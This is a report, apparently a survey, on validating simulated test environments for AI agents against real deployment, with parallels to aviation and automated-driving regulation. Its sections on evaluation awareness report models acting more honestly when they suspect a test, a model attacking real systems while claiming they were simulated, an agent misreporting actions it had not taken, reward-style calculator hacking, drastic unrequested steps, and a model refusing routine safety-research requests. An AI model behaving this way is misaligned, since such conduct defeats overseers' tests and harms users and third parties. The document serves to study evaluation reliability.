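| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

With groups this small, chance alone would produce an average gap of 4 or 5 points even with a perfect simulator, so the exact order means little. The difference between the two American dialects is better supported because it also appears across all ages, with gaps of 11.7 and 20.3 points. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but the second group had only 22 people.

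An aircraft simulator's qualification specifies the aircraft and its engines. A user simulator's qualification would similarly have to specify the people it represents, because a shop that serves mostly older customers learns little from a simulator checked against students.

### From tested parts to the whole environment

A tool simulator and a user simulator can each pass their own tests and still make a bad environment together. Suppose the simulated customer's instructions state that a parcel never arrived, but the tool simulator invents a record of a signed delivery on Tuesday for the same order. Both messages are realistic, but the agent now faces a customer who appears to be lying, so the evaluator learns nothing about how it handles ordinary complaints. Testing the simulators separately could not have found this fault, because it is a contradiction between them.

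Small errors can also grow as the agent acts on them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without one wrong value in the agent's first tool call, formatted correctly so that the tool could accept it. The share of sessions ending in an error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 points. Gurram changed the agent's request, not the tool's reply, but a simulator that returns the wrong customer's record would leave the agent in much the same position. A panel of language-model judges put the overall increase at only 2.5 points, so even a test of the complete system can miss such a fault if it relies on judges like these.

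Caban proposes a simple rule for how losses combine. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when somebody generates the tasks, 80% when simulated users replace real ones and 75% when an automatic judge scores the results, the whole keeps at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42,

or 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic and not a theorem. It is a useful warning against quoting the score of the best component, but nobody has a way to measure "validity" as a percentage that can be multiplied like this. Errors in different parts can also cancel. Customers who are too helpful raise an agent's success rate, and tools that fail too often lower it, but the match would disappear with a new agent that handles tool failures better.

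Aviation regulators allow tests of a simulator's subsystems but also require tests of the complete simulator, partly because delays in the subsystems add up. The same combination makes sense for agents. Open-loop tests of the parts can locate faults, but a claim about the agent's behaviour in production needs a closed-loop comparison with all the parts running together.

None of these studies makes that comparison in full. OpenAI replayed the same model with simulated tools and compared its misbehaviour with production, but each replay ended before the user could respond. Zhou and colleagues used real people for whole conversations, but the airline and the shop were fictional. Their human results can be used to qualify the simulated customers for use in tau-bench, but not to show that tau-bench resembles a real airline's service desk.

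A company with an agent already in use could run it with simulated tools and customers together, on tasks matched to its logs, and compare whole sessions with real ones. It would have to check the final state of its records as well as the conversations. For a new agent, Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same. This would be much cheaper than using people throughout, but the smaller set would have to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 100 tasks per agent, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, as large as the difference Seshadri and colleagues found when they changed only the simulator.

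## Whether a model can tell the test environment from deployment

Even if every simulated tool and customer closely matched the real ones, an agent might recognise the test from some other clue and therefore behave differently. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*.

Aviation regulators have no equivalent check, because an aircraft doesn't fly differently when it is being simulated. Pilots know when they are in a simulator and may concentrate harder in front of an examiner, but the examination mainly measures skill, and concentration alone won't enable a pilot to land in a crosswind. A safety test of an AI agent often measures choices, such as whether the agent deletes files without permission. If an agent holds back only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass the test and then delete files in real use.

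Same-model replay detects this effect along with the environment's other errors, but it works only for models already in use. An unreleased model may recognise tests better than its predecessor, so researchers also measure evaluation awareness directly.

### Stated awareness and answers to a direct question

One common measure is how often a model mentions, in its replies or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. Another is how accurately it classifies transcripts as tests or real use when a researcher asks it to.

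How often a model recognises a test can differ greatly from how often it says it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. Someone who looked only at the disclosure rate would have concluded that awareness was falling.

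Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat how often a model writes that it is being tested as a lower bound on its awareness, because it can recognise a test without writing that down. They consider a model's ability to classify transcripts as test or deployment probably closer to an upper bound, since it might never think about the question unless asked.

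Neither bound is exact. A model that mentions a possible test may go on to treat the situation as real. A direct question can also suggest to the model that it is being tested, and the model might answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues say that no work so far, including their own EvalDetectBench, has checked whether models answer honestly.

### Replayed conversations compared with real ones

Williams and colleagues used both measures on GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read transcripts of its real conversations, replays of its own conversations, and its answers in conventional tests. The researchers also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or judge the response.

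| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot, and the classifier's reasoning mostly cited obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

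Replay does well here largely because real users wrote the messages for their own purposes, which is a major advantage over invented tests.

However, the classifier had to tell tests from production, which is different from telling a replay from the original. A replay with a broken browser tool might look like an ordinary conversation in which a tool failed, with no sign of a test for the classifier to detect. The replays that missed most of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking may have looked just as ordinary. Similar rates in the first two columns are therefore evidence that replay does not look like a test, not that the environment is accurate.

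The two columns also differ slightly. GPT-5.2 stated its suspicions less often in replay than in production, in about 21 conversations compared with about 54, and this gap is unlikely to be chance. An evaluator would normally worry about a model stating suspicions more often in replay.

### Separating the task from the environment

A model can recognise a test because the environment is unrealistic or because the task is unusual. These problems need different solutions, and AISI designed an experiment to separate them (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers started from AISI's logs of staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised each logged session as a task, and the researchers ran these tasks again in their test environment. They also used the environment for scenarios that gave a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research.

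| | Real Claude Code | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff tasks | AISI's logs | The same tasks, run again |
| Opportunities for sabotage | No examples | Invented scenarios |

The two cells in the top row differ only in environment, and the two in the right-hand column differ only in task. If a model can't distinguish the logs from the reruns but easily distinguishes the logs from the sabotage scenarios, it is probably recognising the test from the tasks.

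The test environment was a modified version of Petri, in which one language model plays the user and invents the tool results for the model under test. On its own, this "auditor" model sometimes supplied suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to reconstruct its tools and how it manages a conversation.

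They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. For ordinary tasks, the best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests, and the models often explained that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions.

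In the top row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent in all the logs, but each model judged reruns in which it had itself been the agent. For every model except Sonnet 4.5, the two transcripts therefore also differed in the agent's style. This may have affected the scores, since all six models that Li and colleagues compared in EvalDetectBench rated Opus 4.5's real transcripts as the least test-like. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the environments match, because a judge that is reliably wrong has detected a difference but misinterpreted it.

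Models also mentioned being tested less often in the new environment than in ordinary Petri, but still did so often in the sabotage scenarios. With reasoning switched on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. These figures average every branch of a conversation. The auditor can go back and try a different approach if the model voices suspicion, so the final branch tends to contain less of it. An evaluator who reported only final branches would leave out many of the attempts that failed to convince the model.

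Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may not invalidate a test. If the same unusual task arose in real use, the model would probably be just as suspicious, so the test would still represent its behaviour. This is a good argument, but AISI could not check whether it holds for sabotage, because it had no logs of such tasks from real use.

Sonnet 4.5's refusals provide some anecdotal support. It often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and it also refused two real requests from AISI's researchers, so this behaviour at least was not limited to the tests. One of the real requests was only to format text that described the scenarios.

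### Newer models are better at recognising tests

EvalDetectBench covers more models and more kinds of test. It contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. Li and colleagues asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript and calculated the share of answers that indicated it came from a test.

They report the results as the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model scored highest.

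The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from a coding benchmark as tests when asked to judge the likely motivation behind them, but over 89% when asked where they came from. Li and colleagues chose the best questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. An evaluator who asks only one question may conclude that an environment is realistic when the question was badly worded.

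AISI reported on later models in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

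This figure is hard to interpret alone. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a cautious model might do so often in real use too. To qualify the test environment, the evaluator would need the same model's rate on similar tasks in production.

### When recognition changes behaviour

A test can be obvious and still give the right result if the model behaves the same way regardless. Suppose a model recognises a share qₜ of test sessions as tests and mistakes a share qᵣ of real sessions for tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it thinks it is in a test and m₀ when it does not. If recognition is otherwise unrelated to misbehaviour, then

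test rate − real rate = (qₜ − qᵣ)(m₁ − m₀).

The difference disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in testing and in deployment, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, and cheats in 7% of the sessions it thinks are tests and 34% of the sessions it thinks are real. It will then cheat in about 12% of test sessions and 33% of real ones, so the test understates cheating by a factor of 2.6.

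The cheating rates in this example come from a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

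The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. The 34% also may not be the rate for a model that believes the task is real, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the extra line. But if the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone who qualifies an environment with one model and uses it to test the next, because a clue that barely affected Fable 5.1 would have made Fable 5.2 look far more honest.

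By contrast, the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in production. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective substantially shifted its success rate, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had some of the largest gaps between tests and production. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. Evaluators should therefore record what a model thinks the test is about, as well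 as whether it suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic also looks for awareness in a model's internal activity, which could reveal suspicions that the model doesn't write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found signs that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic discloses little or nothing in its safety report about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for awareness.

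### Attempts to make tests more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits harder to recognise. Their main measure was the *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a copy of the model under test ranked an audit transcript as more realistic than one from real deployment.

Their first technique, *critique refinement*, improves what the auditor writes. The auditor drafts each message or tool result before sending it. A copy of the model under test criticises anything that makes the conversation look like an audit, the auditor rewrites the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the auditor did this for four drafts, with two rounds of criticism each, and a knockout then selected one of the four resulting versions.

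| Model under test | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These are large relative improvements, but Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript 93% of the time. The same model criticised the drafts and judged the result, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's criteria for realism. A different judge might use other clues.

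The more realistic audits also followed their instructions less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in the audits of GPT-5.5 and fell modestly for the other three models. The larger drop was due to GPT-5.5's critiques, only about 9% of which addressed the specific aim of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Removing the sabotage is the easiest way to make an audit about sabotage look ordinary. However, win rates also improved in the audits that followed their instructions.

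Realism also changed which misbehaviour appeared. The refined audits were longer, less blunt and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, although it had refused the same kind of harm when the auditor announced it. Opus 4.8 gave in more often to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it, and in long tasks it reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic audits rarely created the conditions that had prompted them.

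An unrealistic environment can therefore understate one kind of misbehaviour and overstate another, and a single overall score could hide both errors. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a related result from Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

Evaluators could also use the extra computing time to run longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it pursue several branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but it was less realistic. Longer audits are better for finding out what a model can be pushed into doing, but qualification requires an estimate of what it would normally do, and refined audits are better for that.

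The other technique, DISH, runs the model inside a real harness such as Claude Code and intercepts its traffic to control the model's input. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but no other model's rose above 3%. Combining the two techniques gave the best results on these scenarios, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

They also repeated AISI's comparison by starting audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. With either technique alone, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, so these models could still usually pick out the real session even when both sessions had the same task. This is much worse than AISI's result with older models. Better judges are a likely reason, but the methods also differed, since AISI had summarised each whole session and these audits began with only the user's first message.

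Two other projects bring more real material into the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work by Connor Kissane, Monte MacDiarmid and Fabien Roger, who gave Petri's auditor real system prompts and tool definitions. In their comparison, models had rated 95% of Petri audits as less realistic than the real transcripts paired with them. In LURE, Igor Ivanov and David Africa replay a real agent session and add the test request at the end, which makes the test nearly as realistic as a genuine conversation. This resembles OpenAI's replay, except that the last request is invented, so an evaluator can choose what to test. The request has to fit the session, or the model may recognise the test.

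### How much an undetected difference can hide

Suppose a judge reads transcripts one at a time, half of them from deployment and half from the test environment, and the best possible judge identifies the source correctly with probability a. The value of a limits how much the rate of any behaviour can differ between deployment and the test environment.

To see why, use the behaviour itself as a crude judge. Answer "test" whenever the behaviour appears in a transcript and "real" whenever it does not. If the behaviour appears in a share t of test transcripts and r of real ones, this judge is right with probability

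½t + ½(1 − r) = ½ + ½(t − r).

It can't do better than the best possible judge, so t − r is at most 2a − 1. Swapping the two answers gives the same limit for r − t.

| Accuracy of the best possible judge | Largest possible difference in any rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 62% | 24,000 |
| 51% | 2,000 |
| 50.1% | 200 |
| 50.01% | 20 |

An accuracy of 51% is close to chance, but it still allows the rate of a behaviour to differ between the sandbox and deployment by 2,000 cases per 100,000. Many of the behaviours that developers want to forecast occur about 10 times per 100,000. If such a behaviour occurred 30 times per 100,000 in the sandbox, the rate would be wrong by a factor of three, yet a judge relying on that difference alone would be right only 50.01% of the time.

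Collecting enough transcripts to solve this is impractical. To limit the difference in rates to 5 per 100,000, the best judge's accuracy must be no higher than 50.0025%. Even if a judge scored exactly 50%, an evaluator would need about 1.1 billion transcripts to show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy was below that limit. For similar precision, comparing the rates directly takes about a million responses each from the test environment and deployment.

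A more serious problem is that the limit depends on the best possible judge, and a real judge may miss clues that a better one would find. An accuracy of 70% proves that the transcripts differ, but an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the judge is poor. This kind of test can therefore expose a bad environment but can't establish that one is good.

Accuracy in pairwise comparisons needs a different conversion. Suppose 10% of test transcripts contain something that never appears in real ones, 10% of real transcripts contain something that never appears in tests, and the rest are indistinguishable. A judge who reads single transcripts recognises 10% of them, guesses the rest, and is right 55% of the time. A judge who sees one of each recognises at least one transcript in 19% of pairs, guesses the rest, and is right 59.5% of the time. No behaviour's rate can differ by more than 10 points between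 test and deployment, but putting 59.5% into the single-transcript formula would give a limit of 19 points.

The formula therefore still gives a safe upper limit for pairs, though that limit may be too high. If 62% were the best possible pairwise accuracy, the best accuracy on single transcripts would be between 56% and 62%. For OpenAI's tool simulator, whose win rate is 49.5%, the limit would be 1,000 cases per 100,000 even if no better judge existed.

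### Real people mistaken for simulated ones

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

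*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

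This makes a model's statement that it is in a test harder to interpret. A model that misbehaves in a sandbox and writes that nothing there is real may write the same thing about a real system, so the statement may not justify discounting the result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

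OpenAI's classifier classified 5.38% of production conversations as looking like tests. If a model mistook real sessions for tests at the same rate, and acted recklessly in 1% of those sessions and no others, it would act recklessly in about 54 of every 100,000 real sessions.

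## Situations that no log contains

A developer uses a test environment to predict future sessions but can check it only against recorded ones. The most serious objection to qualifying an environment this way is that a match with past sessions may not indicate how well it predicts future ones.

### The argument from open-ended tasks

About a dozen numbers describe most of an aircraft's state in flight, including its speed, height, weight, balance, flap setting and the angles at which it meets the air. Twelve variables with ten values each would give a trillion combinations, so engineers can't test them all and use aerodynamics to estimate the rest. The forces on a wing usually change smoothly, so a model that gives the right lift at angles of attack of 4 and 6 degrees will be nearly right at 5. The forces stop changing smoothly in a stall, so the FAA asks for other evidence there.

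No comparable theory connects one agent task to the next. Nobody has a list of variables that describes every request a user might make, and in software a tiny change can have an enormous effect. On many computers, the command `rm -r temp*` deletes all files and subfolders in the current folder whose names start with "temp". With one extra space, `rm -r temp *` deletes almost everything in the folder. A simulated computer that handles one of these commands correctly could easily get the other wrong.

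*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts older simulators for training AI, which had fixed rules and a predefined set of states and actions, with the much more open-ended environments used for language-model agents. The survey also finds that evaluating the fidelity of these environments, meaning how closely they match reality, remains under-researched.

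An agent's behaviour can change as abruptly as a computer's response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small language models give harmful responses to harmful requests. They then had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful response about once in a million attempts. When asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it did so 19% of the time. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so the typical effect is smaller, but it shows that a model's response to one logged request may reveal little about its response to a similar one.

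Such changes are also hard to predict. In the tool-call figures that Liu and colleagues cite, all five models made far more errors in Chinese than in English. All five made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo, a Nigerian language, has much less text online. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, had an error rate of 10% in English, 49.5% in Chinese and 18% in Igbo.

Suppose a sandbox has a booking tool that accepts city names in any language, while the real tool accepts them only in English. If all the logged users wrote in English, the sandbox would match every session. If the company then expanded into China, the sandbox would hide many of the agent's errors.

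The argument implies that no quantity of logs is enough. However many sessions a sandbox reproduces, somebody could build another one that reproduces them equally well but responds differently to the next request. The same is true of flight simulators in principle, but the laws of motion rule out most of the alternatives.

### Four kinds of missing case

Some failures are too rare for the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a replay of one million conversations contains no such failure is

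(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90,

or 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of these failures daily. The failure is also nearly 300 times rarer than the detection threshold of OpenAI's audit.

New tools and abilities create situations that could not have occurred before. Suppose a shopping assistant that used to recommend products can now pay for them. The old logs contain no payments, declined cards or disputed charges, and collecting more logs from the old assistant won't help. Replay can reveal new behaviour with an old tool, as it did with calculator hacking, but here the developer has no record to check the simulated payment tool against. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay works after a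 step change in a model's abilities. The developer would have to run planned tests on the real payment system or a copy of it, much as a more powerful engine normally requires new flight tests.

Users may also change their habits in response to the new model. Suppose 90% of sessions are short tasks, with 1 failure per 100,000 sessions, and 10% are long tasks, with 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is 2.9 per 100,000. If the new model seems so reliable that users give it long tasks half the time, the overall rate rises to 10.5, even if the rate for each type of task stays the same. Even with a perfect test environment, a forecast based on the old sessions would be too low by a factor of 3.6. The developer can reduce this problem by reporting the two rates separately, so that anyone can recalculate the total for a different mix, but that doesn't help if users invent a type of task that isn't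 in the logs.

Evaluators test some high-stakes situations because those situations have hardly ever occurred. For example, an agent might discover that it has the password to switch off the system that monitors it. The number of incidents in real use depends on how often this opportunity arises and how often the agent takes it. A test can estimate only the second, and without real cases evaluators have no log to check the estimate against. AISI had this problem with its sabotage scenarios, which models could also recognise as tests. Evaluators can still check the tools and files around the invented opportunity against ordinary sessions, which would at least rule out some errors.

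### Estimating very rare failures

Better statistics can help most with rare failures. One method is *stratified sampling*, which is like Pinterest's sampling of risky items but applies to whole groups of conversations.

Suppose a program can pick out the 1% of conversations in which a certain failure is most likely, perhaps because the agent has permission to delete data. The failure happens in 1 of every 100,000 of these conversations and never in the others, so the overall rate is 1 in 10 million. In a random replay of a million conversations, the developer would expect to see 0.1 failures. If half of the million come from the risky group, the expected number is five. The developer then weights each group by its real share of conversations:

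0.01 × 5/500,000 + 0.99 × 0/500,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The chance of finding no failures falls from 90% to 0.7%. However, even with no failures in 500,000 conversations from the other group, the true rate in that group could be as high as 6 per million at 95% confidence, which is 60 times the estimated total rate. The estimate therefore relies on the developer's reasons for believing that failures are confined to the risky group.

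Angell and colleagues changed the model instead of the choice of conversations. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gave harmful responses much more often. They then corrected for the alteration with *importance sampling*:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₖ are k responses from the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The original model gives a particular response with probability p, and the unsafe version gives it with probability q.

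Suppose a request has only one possible harmful response. The original model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 attempts, there is a 95% chance that the original never gives it, while the unsafe version gives it about 100 times. Each of those 100 responses is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate.

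On 313 harmful requests, 1,000 samples from the unsafe versions generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples. The experiment also showed that a quick test can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and they relied on a fallible model to judge harm. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces a type of harm that the original produces, the estimate will usually be too low. The estimate applies to a given request and doesn't show how often users make that request.

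In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risk grows with the number of requests. They measured the probability p that each request produces an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. In their main method, −ln p for the riskiest requests shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

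Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests produce the behaviour at least 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, where p is the probability of the behaviour. If it falls by another third, to 3.1, the probability is about 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000. A further fall of a third gives about 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

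Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts could be a useful warning, but an evaluator might want them to be within a factor of 1.5 or 2 for qualification. Each forecast also depends on only the ten riskiest requests in the test. More fundamentally, the method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for more capable models, but they did not study either effect.

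*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) approaches rare behaviour in stages. For example, a program might find the prompts that produce the longest 10% of responses, then search near those prompts for the longest 10% again, reaching the top 0.1% after three stages. The method works with as few as 200 responses and without access to the model's internals. But it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

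These methods are most precise when somebody can specify the inputs exactly. On benchmarks that models have almost mastered, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest events, the search for risky inputs often finds none that trigger the event, and the estimate is then zero.

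### Driving simulators and declared domains

Driving simulators fall between flight simulators and AI sandboxes. Physics governs how a car brakes and steers, but the other road users are people who react to what the car does.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in driverless vehicles, limits the problem by making manufacturers declare an *operational design domain*. This is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, and it can be restricted by place, weather, time of day or type of traffic. A manufacturer that wants to use a simulator as evidence has to show that the simulator is credible for this domain. The manufacturer must:

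- choose what to compare, such as the car's position over time or the moment it starts braking
- set a tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality, and justify it for the purpose of the test
- list the validation scenarios and their limits, covering as much of the domain as possible
- estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's results and add safety margins accordingly

The outcome defines the "envelope" in which the manufacturer may use the simulator. The approval authority reviews the evidence and may run its own physical tests. Unlike the FAA's table for flight simulators, these credibility rules contain no numerical tolerances.

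They do require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. Physics supports assuming this for a car's brakes at an untested speed, but much less so for a cyclist's reaction to a driverless car that hesitates at a junction.

Recorded traffic, like an agent log, can't react. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the recorded van behind it will drive into it. The regulation calls testing with recorded traffic open-loop testing. In its closed-loop testing, the simulated traffic responds to the car, but somebody then has to show that it responds as real drivers would.

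In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left the credibility rules unchanged and added detailed requirements for automated valet parking. The EU had limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and valet parking is the first use for which the European Commission is lifting that limit. Its reasons include mature technology and new steering and braking rules. Valet parking is also unusually confined, with a maximum speed of 30 km/h and a list of required tests, such as stopping for an object on a ramp or just behind a curve.

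The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, including Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A proposed amendment from two weeks before the vote would go further, requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Guidance on applying the rules was still in draft when the commission adopted them, with revisions due in September.

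### General and bounded claims

The argument from open-ended tasks is a convincing objection to the claim that a sandbox can stand in for production for any agent and any task. OpenAI's evidence also counts against this claim, because its environment's errors for GPT-5.2 did not reliably predict its errors for GPT-5.4, although these were successive models in the same product.

A bounded claim is limited to a particular product, period and kind of behaviour. A shop might state that its sandbox reproduced the current agent's rate of unauthorised refunds to within a factor of 1.8 for refund requests in English between September and November. It would add that the claim excludes the new payment tool, other languages and any behaviour rarer than 3 in 100,000 sessions.

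Random sampling can support this claim without a theory that connects one task to the next. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without being able to predict one voter's choice from another's. Similarly, an evaluator can estimate how often an agent makes unauthorised refunds from a random sample of sessions, however varied they are. The estimate applies to the whole population of sessions, so it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do in any one of them.

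The experiment with reworded requests supports this distinction. Individual rewordings had unpredictable effects, but Angell and colleagues could reliably forecast the worst risk among 70% of the rewordings from the other 30%. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. But a developer whose users keep making much the same requests is in a similar position.

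OpenAI's measurements also give some support to bounded claims. For GPT-5.4, switching from its own conversations to its predecessor's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, which shows that the forecast for one behaviour can fail badly even when those for others in the same product match. A bounded claim should therefore cover only measured behaviours.

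Despite the objection, there is also good reason to expect some parts of a sandbox to behave correctly in situations that no log contains. If the sandbox runs the real software on an exact copy of the real files, a command that depends on nothing else should have the same effect whether or not it appears in a log. For example, a real command line will handle the extra space in `rm -r temp *` correctly even if nobody has tested it. There is no such assurance for results invented by a language model or for the behaviour of a simulated customer.

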